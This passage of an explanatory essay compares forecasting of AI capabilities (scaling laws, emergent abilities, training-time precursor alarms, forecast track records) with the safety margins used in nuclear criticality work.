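Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often scores improved smoothly as loss fell on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores closely fit a simple law on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved abruptly.

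The 39 percent figure comes from one earlier study's data, so the share could be quite different for other models and tasks. The 2025 paper also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and showed three on which the trends differed. On a test of common sense, one group's results formed an irregular curve and the other's formed a clean one, though the groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another test, one group's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

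Results also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. In one comparison, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to gain ability faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on code instead. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so its scale may be less reliable for forecasting abilities unrelated to programming.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason why scores are harder to predict than loss. On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each answer a probability, and its score depends on which answer has the highest. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gives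 the correct answer twice the probability that the small model does, but it gets the question wrong and the small model gets it right.

The team tested this with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly models' results correlated with the compute used to train them. On a benchmark of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the result was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40 percent when the team compared the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong answers, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. To predict scores, researchers would also need to predict how much probability larger models assign to the wrong answers.

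This explanation is convincing for multiple-choice tests, but an agent that attacks a computer network has no short list of answers to choose from. It may have to get many steps right in a row, and forecasters would need to model how it fails at each step.

Later work has predicted some scores well. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used a law fitted on smaller models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. The method first predicts the model's loss on a task and then converts that loss into a score. On four of the tasks, which covered programming, social reasoning and general knowledge, the error was around 2 to 3 percent of the true value, or less than two points for a true score of 60.

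Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because scores fluctuate during training. Across the last 30 saved versions of a model with a billion parameters, accuracy on the science questions spanned a range of 1.7 points, so any closer match between a prediction and one version's score is partly due to luck. Tasks with noisier scores also tended to have larger prediction errors, though noise accounted for less than half of the variation in those errors. The team found that predictions can improve when researchers average scores across several saved versions or replace right-or-wrong marks with a measure based on probabilities.

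Choosing the better of two options is also easier than predicting a score. In *DataDecide*, Smith, Koh, Dodge and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and compared them in pairs. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at a billion in about 80 percent of comparisons. A developer picking training data can tolerate being wrong one time in five, but that error rate would be hard to accept when deciding whether a run will produce a dangerous model.

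None of these studies tested the abilities named in companies' safety thresholds, and smooth laws are least useful for an ability that appears abruptly.

### Equal loss and equal ability

If two architectures with the same loss had the same abilities, a developer could avoid some of these difficulties. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found evidence that they do, provided that both models learn from the same data. They compared Llama, a transformer, which looks back over all the earlier text in its context, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of fixed size.

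The team trained a model of each kind with about 420 million parameters and added public models, for a total of more than 6,000 saved versions. They plotted each version's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text fell on almost the same curve. Model size and training method made little difference, but changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly.

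With this result, a developer who trained a new architecture on familiar data could look up what older models had been able to do at each loss, and the new model's abilities would be unexpected only if its loss was also unexpected. Lourie and colleagues rely on the same idea in their work on normalisation. They checked it by comparing their small models' loss with the models' accuracy on several tests, and found that both designs followed the same trend.

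But the loss that Mayilvahanan's team measured reflects only how well a model predicts the correct answer and ignores the wrong ones. In Schaeffer's analysis, predictions begin to break down at a later stage of scoring. On the difficult science questions, the team's Mamba models never did better than chance, yet their loss followed the curve as neatly as on other tests. A safety team that watched only this loss would see steady improvement but not know when the models would start answering correctly.

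The data from older models also stop at the lowest loss those models reached, and developers adopt new architectures to reach lower losses. Developers usually change the training data between generations too, so the old and new models don't learn from the same text, as the rule requires. Reinforcement learning also breaks the link between loss and ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, have nearly equal losses but differ greatly in ability. Mayilvahanan's team suspect that today's architectures may be more alike than they look. If so, the rule might fail for an architecture that learned in a truly different way.

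### Advantages that change with scale

Small tests of a new architecture are most misleading when its advantage over the old one changes as models grow. Researchers have found several cases of this, some involving architectures and others involving methods of training:

| Comparison | At the smaller scale | At the larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer against LSTM: saving in compute for the same loss | 7.9-fold | 29-fold |
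| Looped against plain transformer: loss at equal compute | 0.026 lower | 0.039 lower |
| New optimisers against the standard one: training speed | 1.4 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 36 repetitions of the training text against 24 | 36 is better | 24 is better |

The largest effect comes from the switch to the transformer. Before 2017, many language models used the LSTM, a design that reads text one fragment at a time and carries a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both designs, none with more than 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated a gap of about 77-fold at the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017.

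Suppose a developer knows that the old architecture needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some loss, and finds in small tests that a new one is eight times as efficient. The developer would expect the new architecture to reach that loss after 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. If its true advantage at that scale were 77-fold, it would get there after 1.3 × 10²³, about a tenth of the expected amount. This resembles the dangerous kind of 1/M plot, in which extrapolating from the early points puts the threshold further away than it is. However, the figure of 77 is also an extrapolation from very small models, so Lourie's warning about such estimates applies to it too.

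Gundlach's team also found that combining the changes they had tested separately gave a total gain over the LSTM of 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. A developer therefore can't reliably calculate a new design's performance from separate tests of its parts.

More recent designs show smaller changes. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layers more than once. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares several such designs at three amounts of compute. One looped version beat the plain transformer by 0.026 at the smallest amount, 0.025 at the next and 0.039 at the largest. Someone with only the first two results would have concluded the lead was constant. These differences are small, and the models are far smaller than leading systems, so the trend may not continue.

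A new training method's advantage over the standard one can shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best new ones trained a model of 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimiser did, but a model of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Their lead was also smaller than earlier papers had reported, partly because those papers had not tuned the standard optimiser well.

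*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) also attributes the shrinking lead largely to tuning. It shows that these optimisers' performance on larger models depends heavily on how researchers adjust the settings as the models grow. This fits with what Lourie's team found about small models. It also means that when a new design's advantage seems to grow or shrink with scale, researchers may be unable to tell whether the design or the tuning is the cause.

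The better of two training options sometimes becomes the worse one after a modest change in model size. When developers run short of text, they train on the same text repeatedly. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model of 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. The reversal depends on how the loss from each option changes with size, so measurements at a single size cannot reveal it, however precise they are.

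Image models show a similar reversal on a different measure, how closely their internal activity matches the brain's visual system. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), a brain-inspired design led when training data were scarce, but transformers caught up as the data grew and could then overtake it. Differences between architectures generally narrowed with scale, the opposite of what Gundlach's team found for language models. So developers have no general rule for correcting the results of small tests.

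### Calculations outside their checked range

Criticality engineers similarly don't know how large a calculation's error might be when they use it for materials or conditions outside its area of applicability, the range over which specialists have compared it with experiments. The supervisor at the Kurchatov Institute extrapolated in this way in February 1971, when he assumed that changing the reflector would matter as little in a new core as it had in an earlier one.

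An engineer can often stay within the range that experiments have checked by finding an experiment that resembles the new case or doing one, as the staff at Mayak did for their plant's vessels. A developer who uses small models to predict a much larger one always goes outside that range, at least in size, and would have to train the large model to check the prediction.

The engineer can also rely on physics. A computer code calculates k from the positions of the materials and measured data on how neutrons interact with each kind of nucleus, and those interactions stay the same in an unfamiliar arrangement. The constants in a scaling law only summarise how certain models behaved. When the architecture changes, ε and the exponents may change too, and a developer has to estimate them again from new models. The old constants may be a fair starting point for a small change to a familiar transformer,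 but there is little reason to trust them for a design as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM.

### The record of capability forecasts

Engineers can compare their calculations with a long list of measured critical assemblies. The nearest public equivalent for leading AI systems is the record of forecasts that people made about them. In October the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes his own predictions, several of which were badly wrong. The forecasts in this table were all for the end of 2026:

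| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

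Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd now thinks his median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

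He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one. He also misread low scores. When steady progress doubles a low score each period, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20, but someone who expects another two-point gain from 10 would predict 12.

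OpenAI's loss shows the same danger in extrapolating a trend. Anyone who extended the trend up to February 2026 would have missed the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and a colleague later measured. A scaling law describes what happens when developers apply more compute to a given method, so it can't predict when they will find a better method or fix a problem with the old one.

To study whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to past results and judged each by how well it predicted other results held back from the fitting. This is only a partial safeguard, because it can expose a curve that merely fits the past but can't rule out a future change.

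Todd's comparison doesn't test scaling laws directly, because the forecasters were judging the combined effect of pretraining, reinforcement learning, better tools and investment, often with little inside information. A developer knows more about its next model, but has to allow for most of the same influences when predicting whether that model will pass a capability threshold. The forecasting errors were also mostly in the unsafe direction, so people who relied on the forecasts would have expected to have more time than they did. The errors at Sandia were safer, because the predicted critical points were too low and the experimenters would have stopped early.

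The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

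## Sudden capability jumps and the search for early signs

An experimenter can tell from the amplification M that an assembly is close to critical while it is still subcritical. An AI developer would need a similar quantity that grows noticeably before a dangerous ability appears. Yet language models have often seemed to gain abilities without warning, scoring no better than chance at several sizes in a row and then much better at the next.

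### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' scores. Three-digit addition is a well-known case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion.

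A flat score can mislead even specialists. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with roughly eight times as much training compute and no major change in architecture.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers build the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two older models with 137 and 175 billion did not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. An engineer can calculate how a new arrangement changes the critical mass, but researchers located these abilities only by training models below and above the size at which they appeared.

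Wei and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, a term from physics. Krakauer and colleagues object to this use of scientific vocabulary. For them, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. A sudden rise in a test score doesn't show that this has happened inside a model. The resemblance between graphs of test scores and neutron counts is therefore weak evidence that the two have similar causes.

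### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If the test gives credit only when all ten steps are right, the expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

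| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The model in the middle row gets eight steps out of ten right but fails the whole task almost nine times in ten. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability had suddenly appeared between the second model and the third.

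The same reasoning links test scores to loss. If a model's loss on each fragment of an answer is l, its chance of getting that fragment right is e^(−l), and its chance of getting n fragments right in a row is about e^(−nl). As the loss falls smoothly, the score can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply, especially for longer answers.

The rise in addition scores looks less abrupt when converted to accuracy per digit. If a correct answer needed three digits and errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent would correspond to getting each digit right about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the time. There was also no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show how sudden the change was within that range.

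Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic. When they counted the wrong fragments in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In the ten-step example, a model with a 0.1 percent success rate would probably fail 100 attempts in a row, and testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

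They also examined claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed cases. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option highest. The team also created apparent jumps where nobody had reported any. The average error of a family of small networks that reconstruct images fell smoothly, but the networks seemed to gain the ability abruptly when the team counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

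If a dangerous ability followed this pattern, the third premise would hold for it. Developers could score individual steps, or run thousands of attempts, and see progress well before the model completed the task reliably. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, drew a much broader conclusion, announcing that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The paper itself says only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

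### Harm that needs every step

Giving partial credit is useful for forecasting, but partial success may be worth nothing to an attacker. Someone who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has still not broken in. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that in many settings that matter for policy, the outcome people care about may be all-or-nothing. In the table, raising the chance of success per step from 0.8 to 0.95 makes complete success more than five times as likely. If only complete success matters, the jump in the right-hand column would be a real jump in danger, even though a smoother measure could have predicted it.

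An average over steps can also hide a single weak step. Suppose a model gets nine steps right 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 1 percent of the time. It averages 89 percent per step but completes the task less than 1 percent of the time. If a small improvement in training brings the last step up to 99 percent, the average rises by ten points and the success rate jumps to 90 percent. To find the weak step, a developer would have to measure every step separately, which requires knowing what the steps are. A capable model may also find a way to complete the task using different steps.

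### Jumps under smoother scores

Some abilities still appear abruptly when researchers stop using all-or-nothing scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's pretraining loss with its performance on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

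Rescoring the exam questions by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer did not remove the threshold. A second smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing can score 0.75 by giving each option a probability of a quarter (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). The models' scores were improving towards that value before the threshold.

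This weakens part of the 2023 argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that jumps disappeared in one family of models. Snell and colleagues also found that jumps persisted on two multiple-choice tests when they scored models by probability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on continuous measures of what happens inside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence fits the view that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all.

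Loss falls smoothly, so developers could watch it approach a known threshold such as 2.2, but Du and colleagues identified that value only because some of their models had passed it. The value applies to their training text and their way of cutting text into fragments, so it has no fixed relation to the losses that OpenAI publishes. They did not test designs very different from the standard transformer. They also warn that nobody can be sure whether larger models will have further thresholds, and that nobody can list all of a future model's abilities by extending the trends of weaker ones.

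Loss had already given poor warning of jumps in the 2022 work. On six tasks with apparent jumps, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not tell from this improvement at what size the scores would rise.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size. Before training a model, developers choose a random seed, a number that determines its starting parameters and often the order of the training text. If they trained the same model again with another seed, it might not learn the same things.

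Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The results for a single random seed could jump suddenly or rise fairly smoothly across sizes, depending on the seed. The two groups were still visible when the team used a continuous measure of error.

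Despite these jumps, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but the most common result jumped only in larger models. Someone who trained one model at each size could easily have concluded that the task needed a much bigger model than it did.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a more realistic setting. They took a public language model with half a billion parameters, erased its last layers and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the text, nearly all 80 versions failed to give valid answers. At 10 percent, only some versions learned the answer format. Above 20 percent, all did. A model three times as large learned it reliably at 10 percent.

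The 80 versions formed separate clusters by their loss on the exam questions, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who looked only at the training loss would not have known which kind of model they had.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the timing is random too. They studied Pythia, a set of public models with versions saved throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some models learned it at widely different times and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

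The probability that a model assigned to the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. But the versions were saved 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change could have been gradual within that interval.

These results mean that a developer can't conclude from a single small test run that an ability is out of reach at that size. Suppose 5 percent of runs at some size would learn a dangerous skill. A single run would miss it 95 percent of the time, and ten runs would all miss it 60 percent of the time. The developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. By contrast, two approaches to critical with the same assembly should give the same critical point, apart from small measurement errors.

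Training many small models could also provide an early sign. The share that learn a skill may start to rise while most runs still fail, as in the addition experiments, and a developer could track that share as the models grow. But below the minimum size no run succeeds, so the share is zero and doesn't show how far away that size is. Zhao and colleagues found that the change from no successes to two distinct groups was abrupt. A developer also can't train a leading model dozens of times to learn which outcomes are possible.

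### Why the learning is abrupt

Baherwani and colleagues trace the leaps to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier fragments of text to use when predicting the next one. Each of a transformer's many attention heads assigns weights to the earlier fragments. To continue a repeated sequence of numbers, for example, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the current number and use what followed it. Only a few of the earlier fragments matter, so the useful attention pattern is sparse.

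To test this explanation, the team took the first saved version of a model that could do a task and the version just before it, which could not. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model had therefore been close to having the ability, although its answers gave little sign of it. The test cannot give advance warning, because it requires attention patterns from a model that has already learned the task.

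The team also trained transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern. In one, the model had to work out whether a particular set of three binary digits, out of 16, contained an odd or even number of ones. Looking at only two of the three gives no information about the answer, so finding part of the set doesn't lower the loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the attention heads found another correct set.

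Longer inputs made the right pattern harder to find. On another artificial task, models with the longest inputs made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the team nudged the models' attention towards the correct positions, they began to learn almost immediately. The rule was the same in both cases, which suggests that finding the pattern was the main obstacle.

A change of architecture can therefore change which abilities come early. MLP-Mixer, which combines information from different positions without attention, learned the odd-or-even task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the other task. Mamba and two other architectures did worse than the transformer on both tasks. A developer who knew when a transformer acquired two skills could not assume that a new architecture would acquire them at the same point, or even in the same order.

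All the language models in this study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary. Larger models learned those skills more reliably, so the choice of seed may matter less for skills that a leading model learns easily. Results could still vary from run to run for skills at the limit of its ability, which are the ones a developer would worry about. Nobody has trained enough copies of a leading model to find out.

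### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning smaller models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that it can reveal an ability before it would otherwise appear. A small model that does no better than chance when given only a few examples in its prompt may start to succeed after fine-tuning. With more training examples, even weaker models can succeed.

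They described a model's score with two straight lines:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises at a rate set by A. Fine-tuning on D examples moves E to a higher loss, which weaker models can reach. The team found that this shift fits the formula

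E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants estimated from the fine-tuned models. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and the formula gave the loss at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

The team fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of training, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When the team used all the small versions, its predictions for four tests came within 0.1 of the true loss. It then removed the strongest small versions to see how far ahead it could still predict.

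| Test | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

A fourfold increase in compute corresponds to roughly twice as many parameters and twice as much text. A warning that far ahead is useful to a developer who increases scale in small steps, but it doesn't let a small experiment show what a much larger run would produce. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted scores for a model trained with about 1,000 times more compute, but only for an ability that its smaller models already had.

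The margin of 0.1 is also less precise than it sounds. In another experiment, on a hard programming test, the team predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the largest, 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to check the prediction.

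Nobody knew why fine-tuning worked this way. It might have sped up a change already under way in the model, or drawn out an ability the model already had. All the models were ordinary transformers, and Snell and colleagues warn that the method may not carry over to substantially different architectures. It may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Another difficulty is that applying the method to a dangerous ability would require the developer to collect examples of the dangerous task and deliberately train models to do it.

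### A precursor that appears during training

Other researchers look for a warning within a single training run. This is closer to an approach-to-critical experiment, because a developer can save the model, pause and decide whether to go on. The method requires a precursor, a measurable change that reliably comes before the ability.

The best-understood example is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the model predicts B. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how attention heads that attend to the previous fragment develop first, and induction heads then build on them to produce this ability. An earlier study of 34 models found that all those with more than one layer acquired it abruptly.

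*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether heads that attend to the previous fragment could predict when induction would appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. He set an alarm to go off when a head's attention to the previous fragment passed a fixed level.

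The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models acquired induction. The rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the median warning time was 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the run. Howe used half of the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the correct time for all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule before trying it on new models. The interval was right for all ten models with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for nine of the ten trained on a different artificial language.

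An alarm based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. The models' early performance at copying did not predict the timing, with a rank correlation of −0.03. An outside evaluator who could test the models' answers but not look inside them would have had almost no useful warning.

Howe looked for the same sequence in public models of up to about a billion parameters. The precursor came before induction in all three families he examined. After a billion fragments of training text, one model had the precursor but not yet induction. Howe could not use these models to test whether the alarm predicts differences between runs, because public collections usually include only one run for each set of training settings.

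### False alarms and changed training recipes

An alarm is of little use if it also goes off for models that will never acquire the ability. Howe therefore trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original language, none of the 15 set off the alarm.

He then designed a language to trigger false alarms. In this language, attention to the previous fragment helped to predict the next one even without any repetition, so the precursor was useful for more than induction. The alarm went off in all ten blocked models, although none could acquire induction. The precursor showed only that a model had one of the parts needed for induction.

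Howe fixed this by requiring a second sign, a small improvement in the model's ability to copy. The combined alarm never went off in the blocked models of either language. Among the ten models that could learn induction in the deceptive language, it perfectly ranked the times at which they learned it and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. But Howe could choose two signs that belonged together because he knew how induction worked. Without that knowledge, it would be hard to tell a real precursor from a change that tends to occur at about the same time.

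The alarms also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the precursor and the ability grew 2.27-fold. Halving the number of examples in each update had a similar effect. A forecast of 975 steps would have been badly wrong in both cases.

Howe found that a proportion gave better predictions than a fixed number of steps. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically went off 84 percent of the way to the ability. A developer whose alarm went off at step 5,000 would expect the ability at about step 5,950, and could allow for anything from 5,550 to 6,800. He tested this rule on five new models trained at a different learning rate, and it was right for all of them. He doesn't know why the proportion is so stable, or whether it would hold for another ability or architecture.

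More complicated alarms failed more severely. In another part of the study, Howe used 466 runs that showed grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. He fitted one alarm to several measurements, including the overall size of the parameters. It gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs without raising false alarms on the blocked ones. Most of that warning disappeared on runs with a changed training method. The new method disrupted the measurements that had helped prevent false alarms. A simpler alarm still gave a warning after the change but was more prone to false alarms.

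This is a serious problem for a developer with a new architecture, who changes much more than the learning rate. Howe's alarm needed a particular circuit, a particular ability and some calibration runs, whereas M works for every fissile material. An architecture without attention would have no previous-token head to watch, so researchers would have to find another precursor.

Howe says his results don't establish that the method would work on leading models. He studied one harmless language skill, whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out, in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Developers of leading models also usually train each model only once, with no blocked versions to reveal false alarms. Howe thinks a library of blocked runs is the most practical thing they could take from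 his work, and that they could in principle make one at any scale by removing the training data an ability needs.

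## How safety margins are set for fissile material and for AI

An engineer approving a storage rack for nuclear fuel usually relies on a calculated k. Because the calculation is always slightly wrong, the engineer keeps the calculated value below 1 by a margin based partly on the method's past errors. AI developers also try to keep a margin below their thresholds, or at least to notice when a model comes close. Their margins have to cover errors in tests of what a model can do and in forecasts of what the next one will do.

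### The limit on a calculated k

The American Nuclear Society's ANSI/ANS-8 series of standards covers work with fissile material outside reactors. ANSI/ANS-8.1 contains the general rules, and ANSI/ANS-8.24 covers validation, the process of finding out how far engineers can rely on a calculation method.

Validation starts from critical benchmarks, which are assemblies that experimenters have brought to k = 1 and described in detail. The engineer runs the computer code on each one. A perfect code would give 1.000 every time. Suppose the code gives an average of 0.990 on 30 benchmarks similar to the planned rack. Its bias is then −0.01, so it makes systems look a little further from critical than they are.

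The individual results also scatter around the average. If their standard deviation is 0.0045, the engineer multiplies it by 2.22, a factor from statistical tables for 30 measurements, to get an allowance of 0.01. The engineer can then be 95 percent confident that this allowance covers at least 95 percent of similar cases.

Finally, the engineer subtracts an administrative margin, an extra allowance for errors that the benchmarks would not reveal. With a margin of 0.05, the limit is

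1 − 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.93

The engineer can approve a rack with a calculated k of 0.92 but not one with 0.94, although both values are below 1. If the code had instead overestimated k, giving 1.01 on average, the engineer would normally treat the bias as zero rather than raise the limit.

Having fewer benchmarks raises the multiplying factor, which lowers the limit. In the table, only the number of benchmarks changes, while the bias, scatter and administrative margin stay the same.

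| Benchmarks | Factor | Allowance for uncertainty | Limit on calculated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 0.019 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.013 | 0.927 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 0.010 | 0.930 |
| 50 | 2.07 | 0.009 | 0.931 |

A plant with little evidence has to work further from the threshold, but it can reduce that margin by finding more existing experiments or paying for new ones.

### Where 0.95 comes from

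Many nuclear rules set the limit at 0.95, which is 1 minus an administrative margin of 0.05. Under these rules, the engineer adds the bias and its uncertainty to the calculated k instead of subtracting them from the limit. In the example, adding 0.01 for each to a calculated k of 0.93 gives 0.95, so the two methods agree.

The figure comes from licensing practice. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told power plants to keep their spent fuel pools at or below 0.95 with all uncertainties included, and it later wrote the number into its regulation on fuel storage, 10 CFR 50.68. No calculation shows that 0.05 is the right size for the margin, and the regulation itself uses several sizes:

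| Storage condition | Highest permitted k |
|---|---|
| Racks for new fuel, flooded with plain water | 0.95 |
| Racks for new fuel, filled with whatever mist or foam raises k the most | 0.98 |
| Spent fuel pool, counting the neutron-absorbing boron in the water | 0.95 |
| The same pool with no boron in the water | Below 1 |

The margins are smaller for less likely conditions. For fuel plants, the Commission's 2006 staff guidance lets applicants argue for a particular margin by pointing to how closely the benchmarks resemble the process, how strongly k responds to small changes in the process, and how cautious their assumptions are. Specialists can disagree about all of these, so this part of the nuclear margin depends partly on judgement.

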